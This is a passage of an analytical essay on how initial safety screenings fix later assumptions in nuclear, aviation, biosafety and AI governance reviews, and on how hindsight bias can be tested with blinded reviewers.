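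Operators must also keep a written record of each evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The rule doesn't require such records for changes they screen out, although industry guidance encourages them. Auditors therefore have the least paperwork for the screened-out changes, which is where they would look for missed cases.

In each field, the first decision set the assumptions for later ones. Edison's screening treated the new generators as a change in calculation methods, and its evaluation marked the hardware questions as not applicable. Boeing's rating assumed that pilots would react quickly, and the rating did not change when the software became four times as powerful. NIH staff concluded that the EcoHealth work was not expected to produce a dangerous virus, and after that only a tenfold increase in viral growth would reopen the question. OpenAI's governance framework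 requires such assumptions to be written down for accepted risks. That helps only if later reviewers learn when an assumption no longer holds, and the FAA's certification engineers did not learn this about Boeing's.

### What hindsight cannot prove

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong. When they find gaps in the screening, they suspect that the gaps contributed, but the files for projects that went well may have the same gaps. If half of the other steam generator replacements had equally incomplete screenings, the missing entries at San Onofre would be very weak evidence of why its tubes failed. The inspector general did not compare San Onofre's screening with those for other replacements. The NRC's staff reviewed selected documents from other plants to decide whether the rule worked, but did not publish a count of similar gaps.

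Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it was. A void fraction limit of 95 percent stands out to someone who knows that the flow conditions destroyed the tubes. In 2009 it was one figure in a very large file, alongside many others that turned out to be harmless.

A regulator could test this by giving old files to experienced reviewers who don't know what happened. Suppose 20 reviewers each read five files with the names removed, one from San Onofre and four from sound replacements. If 15 objected to the San Onofre design and only two or three objected to each of the others, a full review would probably have caught the fault. If they objected to all five about equally often, the officials who call the design unlicensable would be relying mostly on hindsight. An AI company could run the same test with the file of an update it later had to withdraw.
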